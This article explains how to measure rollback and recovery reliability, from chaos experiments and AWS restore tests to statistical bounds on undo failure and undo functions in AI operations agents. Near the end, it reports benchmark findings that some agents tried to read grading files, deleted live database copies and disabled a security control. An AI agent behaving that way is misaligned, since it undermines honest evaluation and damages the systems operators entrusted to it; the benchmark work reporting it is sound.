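*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a Netflix system that tests whether people can still watch videos when part of the service fails. In one example, the system makes requests to the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped, fail for a random 1% of active users. It uses another 1% as a control group, sends each group to its own small set of servers and compares how many people in each group can start a video.

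The experiments revealed several time limits that engineers had set wrongly. In one case, the system delayed a call by about 900 milliseconds. Because the time limit was much too long, waiting requests occupied every available thread (a slot in which a program handles one task), and the software began to reject new work. The solution was to shorten the time limit.

These experiments have little to do with restore time, since nothing needs restoring once the fault injection stops. They are more useful for measuring blast radius. The payments company could block access to the ledger for 1% of payments and count how many fail. The measured failure rate would replace one of the invented probabilities in its weighted count, but it would apply only to the fault tested. Netflix found that it could tolerate one service returning errors, but it also had an incident in which all of that service's servers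 were missing from the internal directory.

### Practice runs and recovery timers at AWS

Cloud providers now offer some of these exercises as standard features. AWS divides each geographic Region into Availability Zones, which are separate groups of data centres. Its zonal autoshift feature moves a customer's traffic out of a zone when AWS detects a fault there. Customers who use it must also configure practice runs, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. *When ARC schedules, starts, and ends practice runs* says that about once a week, AWS moves traffic for each resource, such as a load balancer, out of one zone for around 30 minutes and then moves it back.

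AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* explains how practice runs are scored. The customer must choose at least one alarm that signals harm. If the alarm goes off, AWS ends the run and records a failure. If the run ends early for another reason, such as a real incident in the Region, AWS records it as interrupted. The remaining zones need enough capacity to carry the full load, so an application that requires 30 servers should have 45 across three zones. Customers can now also start practice runs on demand, and AWS checks that capacity is balanced before each run (AWS, *ARC zonal autoshift practice now supports on-demand runs and balanced capacity pre-checks*, 2025).

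A year of weekly runs produces about 50 dated results for one action, far more than an annual game day. But a success means only that none of the customer's alarms went off for half an hour, so a customer with a badly chosen alarm could pass every time. The runs also don't test how quickly anyone would notice a faulty zone.

In 2025 AWS introduced Region switch, which moves an application to another Region and can move it back, according to AWS's *Amazon Application Recovery Controller now supports Region switch* (2025). The customer can enter an RTO and compare it with the actual recovery time, which the service shows after each run. AWS's *About Region switch* defines the actual time as the time the recovery plan takes to run, plus any further time until the customer's health alarms clear. Including the wait for the alarms is sensible, but the definition leaves out the time before the plan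 starts. By this definition, the payments company would record its 30-minute recovery as 23 minutes.

Region switch also checks permissions, settings and capacity every 30 minutes. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Application Recovery Controller Region switch* still advises customers to run their plans regularly, because an untested plan, like an untested backup, can't be relied on.

### Automated restore tests

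AWS's *Restore testing* describes a feature that restores backups on a schedule. It selects the latest backup or a random one from a period of up to a year, restores it, records the restore time and later deletes the restored copy. Random selection is useful because operators who discover a harmful change late may need an old backup. The listed causes of failure include missing permissions, inaccessible encryption keys and missing network settings, which can break a restore even when the backup is sound.

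A completed restore doesn't show that the data is correct. Customers can add a check for this, but according to AWS's *Restore testing validation*, they have to build it themselves. The restore test also skips any resource that has no backup in the chosen period, so a test of this kind might not have caught GitLab's missing exports. AWS has a separate control that checks whether each resource has a recent backup, and customers need both this control and the restore test.

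Since December 2023, AWS customers have also been able to compare restore times with a target automatically each day (AWS, 2023). The comparison uses only the latest restore, so one fast run can hide several earlier slow ones. AWS does not guarantee restore times and warns in *Controls and remediation* that they can vary with system load, even for the same resources.

### Why drills underestimate recovery time

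Drills usually take place in better conditions than incidents do. Small data sets are a common reason for optimistic results. Suppose a team loads 10 GB in 5 minutes and 20 GB in 6 minutes. Each additional 10 GB adds one minute, which leaves 4 minutes for set-up, so an 80 GB cell should take

4 + 80 / 10 = 12 minutes.

Using the 5-minute result unchanged would underestimate the time by more than half. The calculation also breaks down when a shared component reaches its limit. If the backup store can send at most 40 GB a minute in total, loading all 20 cells at once takes

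4 + (20 × 80) / 40 = 44 minutes.

To check for this, the team should restore one full-size cell and then several at the same time.

Caches make repeated drills look faster because much of the data may already be in fast memory from an earlier drill. Engineers can empty the caches before each drill and keep timing until response times are normal under full load.

Advance notice of a drill lets people read the manual and check their passwords. Netflix runs its experiments only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, or 40 of the week's 168 hours. This is safer, but it doesn't show how staff would respond on a Sunday night. Google has taken down data centre clusters and offices without notice, and Facebook varied the time of day of its drills to include peak hours. A smaller company could announce a two-week window and give the exact start time only to the people who can stop the drill.

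The engineer who wrote a restore script will probably run it faster than anyone else, so Google excludes its experts from the drills. Alternatively, whoever is on call can respond while the expert watches and notes every question the manual should have covered.

A drill can miss the largest delays if every dependency is healthy. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, part of its guidance for AI agents, warns against storing emergency procedures on systems that depend on the failed agent infrastructure. A drill in Region switch's planned mode also times a different procedure from an emergency move, because the unplanned mode skips or changes some steps. Data loss may differ too. Amazon's Aurora database loses nothing in an orderly switchover but may lose data in a failover. The team should rehearse the emergency version and block one dependency in each drill, such as the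 usual login system.

Some differences make a drill slower than a real disaster. Facebook's messaging service drained slowly in tests because many users stayed connected, but in a real disaster the failure cuts many connections, so the service drains faster. The best way to check for all these biases is to compare drill results with real incidents. Krishnan, who led Google's programme, told Network Computing that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

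### Outages caused by drills

Many operators worry that drills will cause outages, and companies that run drills confirm that they can. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Facebook's first drain tests took more than 10 hours and were interrupted many times. In another test, operators restored web traffic before a service it depended on, causing errors that lasted more than five hours, from minute 55 to minute 375. Knight Capital's test-data loss in 2011 also followed a recovery test.

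Supporters reply that a limited scope and stop conditions can contain the harm. Netflix allows its experiments to affect at most 5% of a region's traffic at any time and bans them during a failover between regions. It also automatically stops an experiment that harms too many customers, and Hochstein (2018) reports in *What I have learned doing chaos at Netfix* that this takes under five minutes. Google requires a plan for reverting each test and staffs a command centre throughout. It also exempts services it already knows would fail, since an outage would reveal nothing new. An undo-cost record should count an exempt service as a known failure.

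These limits work best for faults that end when the experiment does. A half-finished database restore may have no safe stopping point, and Facebook's errors continued until an operator restored the missing service. One faulty device that keeps retrying can also produce enough errors to trigger a false alarm and stop an experiment, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise their error threshold substantially. The higher threshold presumably lets some real harm continue for longer.

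Limiting the scope also limits what a drill can find. Hochstein describes a trade-off between running an experiment so large that it causes needless harm and running one too small to reveal whether there is a problem. For example, a fault that affects only one brand of television barely changes Netflix's total. The payments company faces the same trade-off when it chooses between restoring one cell and restoring all 20.

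None of these sources reports what share of drills caused harm, so the risk of a typical drill is unknown. The objection is convincing against a first drill on all live customers, but much weaker against a restore into an isolated copy, where the main risks are cost and extra load on shared systems. Facebook began with small drain tests and gradually enlarged them, which seems the right approach. Avoiding drills is also risky, because the first attempt at a reversal will then happen during an incident.

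### A drill record for the payments release

The payments company starts with a spare cell that serves no shops. The operators load it with 80 GB of data, as much as an ordinary cell of 100 shops holds, and send it 7 simulated payments a minute. They take a database copy and install the suspect release at 10:00. A staged fault begins rejecting some payments at 10:20. The engineer on call knows only that a drill will happen at some point in a two-week window. The results below are invented.

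| Item | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 minutes | 9 minutes, alarm at 10:29 |
| Deciding | 3 minutes | 7 minutes, approval and stop of new payments at 10:36 |
| Executing | 6 minutes | 7 minutes, old code running at 10:43 |
| Reloading state | 12 minutes | 21 minutes, copy loaded at 11:04 |
| Verifying | 5 minutes | 8 minutes, checks complete at 11:12 |
| Recovery time from first errors | 30 minutes | 52 minutes |
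| Data lost | 27 minutes, or 189 payments | 37 minutes, or 259 payments |
| Manual steps | 2, both in the manual | 4, including a search for a new database access key |
| Stop conditions | Errors in any live cell, high load on the backup store, or 2 hours elapsed | None reached |
| Residue | Not tested | Not tested, because the cardholders were simulated |
| Conditions left untested | Several cells at once, a failed login system, a night shift | The same |

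The data loss includes one extra minute because the copy was from 9:59. The restored database was missing 259 payments that appeared in the payment log.

Reloading took 21 minutes, 9 of which were spent searching for the access key. Apart from that search, restoring the code and loading the data took 19 minutes, only one more than expected. The other 21 minutes of delay came from the late alarm, the approval, the missing key and the final checks. If the team had started the clock at the undo command, it would have recorded 36 minutes instead of 52.

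The drill restored the service, but it took longer than the 21.6 minutes the availability promise allows for each reversal, so it counts as a failure. The undo failure rate, previously blank, is now one failure in one attempt.

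## Turning drill results into a bound on undo failure

The payments company's only reversal drill failed, which gives an observed undo failure rate of 100%, but one drill is too few to establish the true rate. A rollback path that fails one time in 20 would fail its first drill 5% of the time, so the result is evidence against failure rates below 5% and not much else. A success would have been equally weak evidence, since a path that fails nine times in ten would pass its first drill 10% of the time.

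Suppose the company now adjusts the alarm, adds the new access key to the manual and keeps a current copy of the records in the old format. It repeats the drill 20 times and meets its 21.6-minute limit every time. The observed failure rate since the repairs is 0%, but an unreliable undo path can pass 20 drills by luck.

### The bound after a run of clean drills

A clean drill reaches the required state within the time limit. If every drill has the same chance p of failing, and no drill affects another, the chance of n clean drills in a row is

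(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 30%, a run of 20 clean drills would happen less than once in a thousand tries. If p were 10%, it would happen about 12% of the time. The run therefore practically rules out a failure rate of 30% but not one of 10%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient was harmed. For 20 clean drills, it gives a bound of 13.9%.

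For longer runs, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients.

| Clean drills in a row | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | No use |
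| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A team that drills once a week would need nearly six years to reach the last row.

The 95% means that if many teams calculate bounds this way, at most 5% of them will get a bound below their true failure rate. It does not mean that this path has a 95% chance of failing less than 13.9% of the time. That claim would require an assumption about how likely each failure rate was before the drills.

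The usual textbook margin of error doesn't work when no drill has failed. It is calculated from the observed failure rate, so zero failures in five drills would give a rate of 0% with a margin of zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this problem through the medical and engineering literature.

A single failure raises the bound considerably. With one failure in 20 drills, the calculation has to include both the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one, which could fall on any of the 20 drills:

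(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ = 0.05.

The solution is 21.6%, although the observed rate is only 5%. The team would need 13 more clean drills to get back below 13.9%.

Published tables may give higher values because they split the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, as *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* does. This split makes the bound after 20 clean drills 16.8%, so an undo-cost record should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

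### Applying the bound to restore times

The same arithmetic works for restore time if the team counts any restore that exceeds the limit as a failure. Suppose 59 independent restores all finish within the limit. If only 95% of restores did so in the long run, the chance of this result would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of restores will meet the limit.

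A procedure that misses its limit in 5% of restores has a 0.95²⁰, or 35.8%, chance of passing 20 tests in a row. Passing all 20 therefore gives only about 64% confidence that the true miss rate is below 5%.

A team without a fixed limit can use the longest of its 59 restore times instead. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of restores will take no longer than that. This method works for any distribution of restore times, but it doesn't show how long the slowest 5% might take.

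### Why average recovery time misleads

Many organisations summarise their recovery times by the mean, or MTTR. Suppose the operators' last ten reversals of ordinary code releases took 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 22, 25 and 234 minutes. The mean is 40 minutes, but no reversal took close to that. Without the longest case, the mean would be 18.4 minutes, so a year's MTTR depends mostly on whether the year includes one very slow reversal.

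Customers can fare worse than the mean suggests. The ten outages lasted 400 minutes in total, and 234 of those minutes belong to one outage. A customer who tries to pay at a random moment during an outage will therefore be in the long one 58.5% of the time. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, gives a formula for that customer's average remaining wait, where X is the length of an outage and E means the average:

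E[X²] / (2 × E[X]) = 5,791.6 / (2 × 40) = 72.4 minutes.

In Brooker's example, half of all recoveries take 30 minutes or less, one in 100 takes at least ten hours, and the mean is just over an hour. Brooker's figure of around six hours for the customers' experience is the full length of the outage an average customer encounters. By the formula, about three hours of that outage remain when the customer encounters it.

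Skewed durations also make improvements hard to see. Davidovič, a Google engineer, tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021) with simulations based on three companies, each comparing two samples of incidents, one with every duration cut by 10%. According to FireHydrant's *What are MTTx metrics good for?*, the MTTR still got worse in 38% of the simulations for Company A, 40% for Company B and 20% for Company C. Without the cut, it would have got worse about half the time, so for Companies A and B the mean was only slightly better than chance at detecting the improvement. The result for Company C was probably better because it had more data. It recorded 609 incidents in 2019, against 173 and 103 for the others, according to slides by Nash (2022).

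*Comparing Apples and Volkswagens* describes more than 10,000 reports from about 600 organisations in the VOID, a database of public incident reports that Nash founded. Every company's durations were skewed in the same way, with many short incidents and a few very long ones. When Nash repeated the 10% simulation on these data, only a company with thousands of incidents came close to showing the improvement reliably, and even that company's mean was sometimes wrong. The durations are also uncertain, because people disagree about when an incident began and ended. Public reports are a selective sample, but their skew is similar to what Davidovič found.

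Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) goes further and argues that durations follow a power law, which would make trends in the mean worthless. If a power law's tail is heavy enough, its true mean is infinite, and the observed mean keeps jumping no matter how many incidents a company records. The article presents this as a personal belief. Benninghoff's *Measuring Incident Duration* (2025) considers a lognormal distribution a better fit. A lognormal distribution is also skewed, but its mean is finite.

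### What defenders of MTTR answer

The dispute over MTTR continues. At SREcon 2026, Forsgren called it "your headline output metric" in *The WTF Problem* (2026). Two other attendees objected in a podcast recorded there, Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026). Alexander pointed out that a three-week incident may barely affect a business, while a ten-minute one may do serious harm.

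One defence is that large improvements are detectable. Benninghoff simulated incidents with a typical duration of 70 minutes and compared geometric means, which average the logarithms of the durations so that long incidents count for less. With 100 incidents before a change and 100 after, the test detected a 10% improvement only 9% of the time but a 50% improvement 97% of the time. Detecting the 10% improvement reliably took about 4,000 incidents on each side, or 80 years of data for a company with 100 incidents a year. Benninghoff agrees that organisations should drop the ordinary mean but argues they should keep the durations. Studies that combine data from many companies can also have enough incidents to find real differences.

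DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, responded by narrowing the metric. The old definition mixed failures caused by software changes with external events such as data centre outages, according to Harvey's *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (2026). In 2023 DORA replaced it with "failed deployment recovery time", which covers only recoveries after a change to production. The new metric is much closer to undo cost, and the incidents it covers are more alike. But a few difficult reversals can still dominate the mean, and Datadog's monitoring tool, *Change Failure Detection*, reports the median.

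These replies justify collecting recovery times and comparing them across large groups, but not using the mean of ten drills to decide whether the next reversal will meet its limit.

### Percentiles and the worst case

A percentile is the time within which a given share of recoveries finish. The City of Fort Lauderdale's *Response Times and Statistics* gives the 90th percentile for the city's fire service because residents can't tell from an average how long most calls might take. An undo-cost record should give the median, a high percentile, the longest time and the number of attempts.

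The median alone can hide very slow reversals. For the ten code reversals it is 18.5 minutes, and it would be the same if the longest had taken 2,340 minutes instead of 234. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* uses the median with two other measures. GitLab still uses the name MTTR but defines it as the median over 30 days, with a target of under 30 minutes. It also aims to mitigate more than 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes and counts every incident that takes over an hour.

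Three of the ten code reversals missed the 21.6-minute limit. The observed failure rate is 30%, and the upper bound is 61%. Neither figure can be inferred from the median.

Estimating a high percentile takes many drills. With five drills, a team can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of future recoveries will take no longer than the longest drill. With 20 drills, that share rises to 86%, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. A team with fewer than 59 should therefore report the longest time and the number of drills rather than claim a 95th percentile. Percentiles are also poor at detecting small improvements. Benninghoff notes that Davidovič found neither the median nor the 95th percentile reliably revealed the 10% gain.

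### Repeated drills are not independent

All these bounds assume that the drills are independent trials. Twenty drills on the same spare cell, with the same data and the same script, are closer to one trial than to 20 independent ones. The problem is worse in software because many faults are deterministic. Nearly 90% of the upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied occur every time, given the right versions and operations, so a drill that omits those operations will pass however often the team repeats it.

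Medical researchers face a similar problem when they treat the same patient several times. Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, followed 2,424 children who received 10,249 applications of a dental varnish and found no harm that they attributed to it. A child who tolerates the first application will probably tolerate the next, so the applications are not independent. The researchers couldn't estimate the correlation without any harmful events, so they calculated the upper bound on the rate of harm for three assumed values of the correlation. The bound rose from 0.035% with no correlation to 0.148% with complete correlation.

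The same correction works for drills. If a team runs n drills in groups of m, and r is the correlation within a group, the effective number of drills is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Suppose the payments company ran its 20 clean drills as five in each of four cells.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of drills | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 36.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 52.7% |

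The company can't determine from the 20 results which row applies. It can lower the correlation by varying the cell, data, staff and hour, and by blocking a different dependency each time, so five varied drills may provide more evidence than 20 identical ones.

### From calm days to incidents

The bound applies only to reversals made under drill conditions. Real incidents are usually harder, and more drills of the same kind will not reduce that difference.

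A team can at least estimate how much it matters. Suppose one incident in ten also disables the login system, and the reversal then always fails. If the failure rate in other incidents is at the drill bound of 13.9%, the overall rate is

1 − (0.861 × 0.9) = 22.5%.

The one-in-ten figure is a judgement, so the result is an estimated value even though the drills were measured.

Reversals during real incidents provide a check on the drill results, and the team should count them separately. Suppose one of the company's next three fails. A path with a failure rate of 13.9% would produce at least one failure in three attempts 36% of the time, so this would not show that incidents are harder than drills. But the upper bound on the failure rate from those three incidents alone would be 86.5%. Adding them to the 20 drills would give a more reassuring figure, mostly because the easier drills would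 outnumber the harder incidents.

### When evidence expires

Even varied drills show only how the system behaved when they were run. A team can let results expire after a fixed period, discard them after a relevant change, or supplement them with evidence from similar actions.

Expiry by date is the easiest rule to enforce, and it catches slow changes that nobody records, such as growing data sets and expiring certificates. But it limits how low the bound can go, because older results no longer count. With weekly drills and a six-month expiry, a team never has more than 26 current results, so its bound can't fall below 10.9%. Daily automated restores with a 90-day expiry could bring it down to 3.3%. The main risk is that a result can become worthless long before it expires. For example, a drill from Monday is poor evidence on Wednesday if Tuesday's release changed the record format.

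Expiring results after relevant changes deals with that case, but somebody has to recognise which changes are relevant, which Knight Capital failed to do with Power Peg's counter. Discarding all results after every release would leave a team that deploys ten times a day with almost no evidence. Forsgren warns that teams using AI assistance deploy more often, which would make this problem worse. A workable compromise is to list in advance what each path depends on, such as data formats, access keys and database versions, and discard results only when something on the list changes.

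The payments company improved its procedure after the first drill failed, so it has a reasonable case for starting a new count, with no failures in 20 drills and a bound of 13.9%. If it includes the first drill, it has one failure in 21 and a bound of 20.7%. A team that restarts the count after every failure and repair will always report zero failures, however often the path breaks. The record should include the earlier failures and the repair that was meant to fix them.

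Pooling uses results from similar actions to form a prior, which is a distribution of how likely each failure rate seems before the drills. Suppose comparable reversals have failed about 5% of the time. The company could represent this with a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with parameters 1 and 19. Each clean drill adds one to the second parameter. After 20 clean drills there is a 95% probability that the rate is below

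1 − 0.05^(1/39) = 7.4%.

The prior carries almost as much weight as the 20 drills. If the comparable reversals only redeployed code, while this one also has to convert stored data, the 7.4% is far too low. Pooling can also hide outdated results, because they may remain in the prior after the team has dropped them from the drill count.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) favours informative priors and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Priors intended to be neutral can give different results. After 20 clean drills, one common choice gives an average failure rate of 4.5% and another gives 2.4%. People can also choose badly when they treat upper bounds as expected rates. A path with five clean drills has a bound of 45%, while one with 20 failures in 100 drills has a bound of about 28%, so choosing by the bound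 alone would favour the path that failed in one drill out of five.

For a path that can destroy customers' data, the safest approach is to apply both expiry rules and keep any pooled estimate in a separate row. The payments company's entry would list no failures in 20 drills since the repair, one failure before it, and an upper bound of 13.9% if the drills are independent or 36.2% if the correlation is 0.5. It would expire after six months, or sooner if the record format, access keys or database version changed.

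## Checking the undo that AI operations agents claim to have

Some AI operations agents have an undo function that their designers say can reverse a repair that goes wrong. That claim is unverified until someone times the undo and checks the result. Published evaluations mostly measure how often the agent eventually fixes the fault. An undo function can raise that rate considerably and still be slow or incomplete.

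### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) makes an unusually explicit promise of reversal. It describes four agents that look after services running on Kubernetes. One detects faults, one diagnoses them, one repairs them and one undoes failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system, and a lock prevents them from doing so at the same time.

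The repair agent works in transactions, a database term for groups of changes that a system either keeps or reverses as a whole. Each transaction has four steps.

1. The agent records a checkpoint of the current state.
2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It calculates how severe the fault is now and compares the result with the severity at the checkpoint.
4. If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses them.

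Severity is a weighted count:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × breaches of service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

All three weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinite severity. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops a program, patches it and starts three copies. Severity goes from 15 to 22 and then to 11, so the changes stay. In another, the patch contains a faulty program image. Severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

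The undo agent works from a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry holds a command and the earlier state of whatever that command changed. If the repair agent patches a program twice, the undo agent reverses the second patch before the first. This method suits Kubernetes because Kubernetes works towards whatever state its operators describe, so restoring the old description is often enough to undo a change. STRATUS also rejects destructive commands it cannot reverse, and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

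### What the no-regression proof assumes

Chen and colleagues prove a property they call transactional no-regression. It holds that severity never rises above its level when the fault was first detected, in any state that the other agents can see. The proof is by induction. Call the first level b. At the start, severity equals b. Now suppose it is at most b at some later point. Three things can happen next:

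- An agent reads from the system, which changes nothing.
- A transaction ends and its changes stay, which the rule allows only if severity has not risen.
- A transaction fails and the undo agent restores the checkpoint, where severity was at most b.

Severity is still at most b in every case, so it can never exceed b.

The third case assumes "Faithful Undo", meaning that the undo restores the checkpoint exactly, so the proof can't be evidence that the undo works. Chen and colleagues say their implementation enforces this assumption through the stack and the ban on irreversible commands. They concede that perfect undo remains "a practical challenge" where applications hold their own data or interact with outside systems. Some operations need compensation instead, and Chen and colleagues' rules may not catch every destructive command.

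The proof would still work with a weaker assumption, that the undo brings severity back to the checkpoint's level or below. But whether an undo does even that is a question for measurement. STRATUS allows nine retries, so one incident may involve nine undos. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail in

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

of such incidents.

Even a perfect undo would leave gaps. Severity doesn't include lost data, so a repair that deleted an hour of payments but cleared every alert would count as an improvement and be kept. The comparison also happens right after the last command, so the suspect payments release, which ran for an hour before errors rose, would have passed. The transaction rule provides no undo after that. The proof also covers only what other agents see between transactions, so it doesn't protect customers, who in the faulty-image example face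 severities of 24 and 30 until the undo finishes.

The lock also stops only STRATUS's own agents from interfering with each other. Customers and engineers continue to make changes, and an undo that restored the whole system to its checkpoint would erase them. STRATUS restores only the objects that its agent changed, which protects payments stored elsewhere. It would presumably still overwrite an engineer's later edit to one of those objects.

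### STRATUS with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two collections of staged cloud faults, using the language model GPT-4o. STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, where the next best agent solved six. When they removed undo but kept retries, each new attempt started from whatever the last one had left behind, and STRATUS solved only three problems. With a single attempt, it solved two. Undo also cut the average time per problem from 1,222 seconds to 812.

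On the other collection, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems with or without undo. In eight of the problems, the injected fault did not survive a restart, so the agent could clear the alerts by restarting programs one by one. Many of its other mistakes were easy to correct on the next attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that side effects too mild to trigger an alert could still build up without undo, but ITBench would not reveal them.

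The AIOpsLab result is good evidence that undo gives the next attempt a better start, although 13 problems is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence that the undo is complete, because an undo that missed a minor setting every time could produce the same score. The evaluation reports success, time, steps and cost for each problem, but not how often an undo restored the checkpoint or how long one took. Cai and colleagues did count successful rollbacks, which is rare.

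### Five classes for 536 tools

STRATUS decides command by command what it can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi instead use a registry that assigns classes in advance to tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. They define the classes as follows.

| Class | What to expect | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing needs undoing | 333 |
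| R1, restorable | The agent can write back the full earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. That share overstates how often agents do irreversible things, because the registry classifies each tool by its broadest effect and lists milder uses as exceptions.

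The review's classes matched the registry's only about half the time, and they differed for nearly all the tools that matter most for an agent with an undo function. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, but the finished review put only two tools in that class. One reason is that the specification doesn't count incidental notifications. If changing a record also sends an e-mail, the registry can still list the change as restorable, while a stricter reviewer would say that an outsider has already seen it. An operator has to choose one of these readings before relying on the class.

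Labels from the tools' makers don't resolve the matter. MCP lets a server mark a tool with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with the registry for 481 tools, and found mismatches for 118. In the study's mapping, no hint could express compensation, so all 13 comparable tools in R2 counted as mismatches. The registry's software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those same rules, so the checks show only that the software applies its classes consistently, not that the classes are right.

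### Exact restores that erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also carried out some of the reversals, which produced more useful evidence than the ratings did. In the file test, restoring the agent's saved copy erased a second writer's work, and the same can happen in Git and in databases. The table compares a simple undo with one that first checks for later changes.

| Later change | Simple undo | Undo with a check |
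|---|---|---|
| A colleague makes a Git commit after the agent's | The colleague's commit leaves the branch and the agent's stays | The undo stops and the colleague's commit stays |
| Somebody adds a row to a database table the agent created | The table disappears, and the row with it | The undo stops and the row stays |

A test can easily miss such losses. Suppose a file contains A, the agent adds B, and a colleague then adds C. Undoing the agent's change should leave A and C, but copying the old file back leaves only A. A test that compares the file only with its starting state would pass this result even though C is lost, and would fail a correct undo.

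In the Git case, the simple undo, as documented, moves the branch back by one commit. This works only if the newest commit is the agent's. If a colleague has committed since, the command removes the colleague's commit instead. In this test, the colleague's file was still on disk afterwards, so the work was recoverable.

The SQLite experiments add a method for undoing a change to a single value. The agent's update took effect immediately, so the database's own rollback command could not reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value beforehand and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the old value when somebody had since changed a different row, and left the newer value in place when somebody had changed the same row.

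The result of an undo test also depends on what the test compares. For the pending Git merge, the undo restored the branch, the files and the list of staged changes. It lost only the markers Git uses to recognize that a merge is in progress. The undo would have passed if the test had not compared those markers.

The same action can have a different class on different machines, so a single label for "close tab" would be wrong for some cases. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a plain text box and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text and Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an unsaved rich-text editor. All three restored the whole draft when the page had saved every keystroke locally.

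All of these are small tests on invented files, chosen by the researchers to probe particular claims, so they can't show how often such losses occur. The later changes were also always made before the undo began, but a production system keeps changing while an undo runs.

### What surveys and benchmarks measure

Research on agents of all kinds rarely measures recovery. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and found that none of the 435 gave a success rate or a cost for recovery after an agent's stored state became corrupt. By comparison, 269 of the works dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey calls its counts estimates rather than a census, and few of the agents it covers repair infrastructure. But most of its search rounds looked specifically for rollback, deletion and related topics, so a poor search is unlikely to explain the shortage.

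The survey also describes how recovery can cause new harm. After an agent returns to a checkpoint, it may send a slightly different version of an earlier request. The outside service treats this as a new request, so a customer could pay twice. To prevent this, the system has to record the result of each request it cannot reverse and reuse that result instead of sending the request again.

Recent benchmarks come closer to measuring undo, but still mostly score the final result. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 staged faults on live test systems. When an agent declares a repair finished, a program checks that the fault is gone and the service is healthy. STRATUS, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the highest repair rate at 78.5%. Clark and colleagues credit its undo-and-retry method, but they didn't test a version without undo, and several of them also built STRATUS.

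STRATUS lost its lead when the test systems also had brief, unrelated disturbances. It fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same model, reached 76.3%. This may be because a passing disturbance changes the alert count when STRATUS compares it, so STRATUS reverses a good repair or keeps a bad one. The benchmark does not score individual undos, so its results can't confirm this.

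*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what agents leave behind. It tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents passed 91.5% of checks on the immediate repair, 80.9% of checks that the repair survived a restart or a reapplied configuration, and 38.9% of checks for leftovers. The last figure comes from two tasks. In one of them, agents had to clear a marker showing that an incident was still open, and they did so in one of 54 checks.

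InfraBench also scores some side effects, such as whether other machines remain reachable and whether existing data survives. A language model reviewed the agents' logged commands, and 27 of 16,511 ended up with a warning. Most of these were attempts to look at the grading files, but some agents deleted live copies of a database, and two switched off a security control across a seven-machine storage system. InfraBench does not yet check rollback, but Gao and colleagues plan to add it in the next version.

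Diagnosis can affect undo before any repair begins. In a database recovery task, just opening the damaged database could discard the log that the agent needed to recover it. The study found this kind of destructive diagnosis in 13 of the 18 combinations. STRATUS's proof assumes that reading changes nothing, so an operator should verify this for each diagnostic command.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an undo directly, though on engineering tasks in a file directory rather than on live infrastructure. The system records the agent's context (its instructions, messages and tool results) together with its working files, so a stuck agent can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. With GPT-5.4, this raised success on 82 tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. The researchers also continued 50 failed runs, each with and without rewinding. Agents rescued 30% of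 the runs when they could rewind, compared with 8% when they could only carry on.

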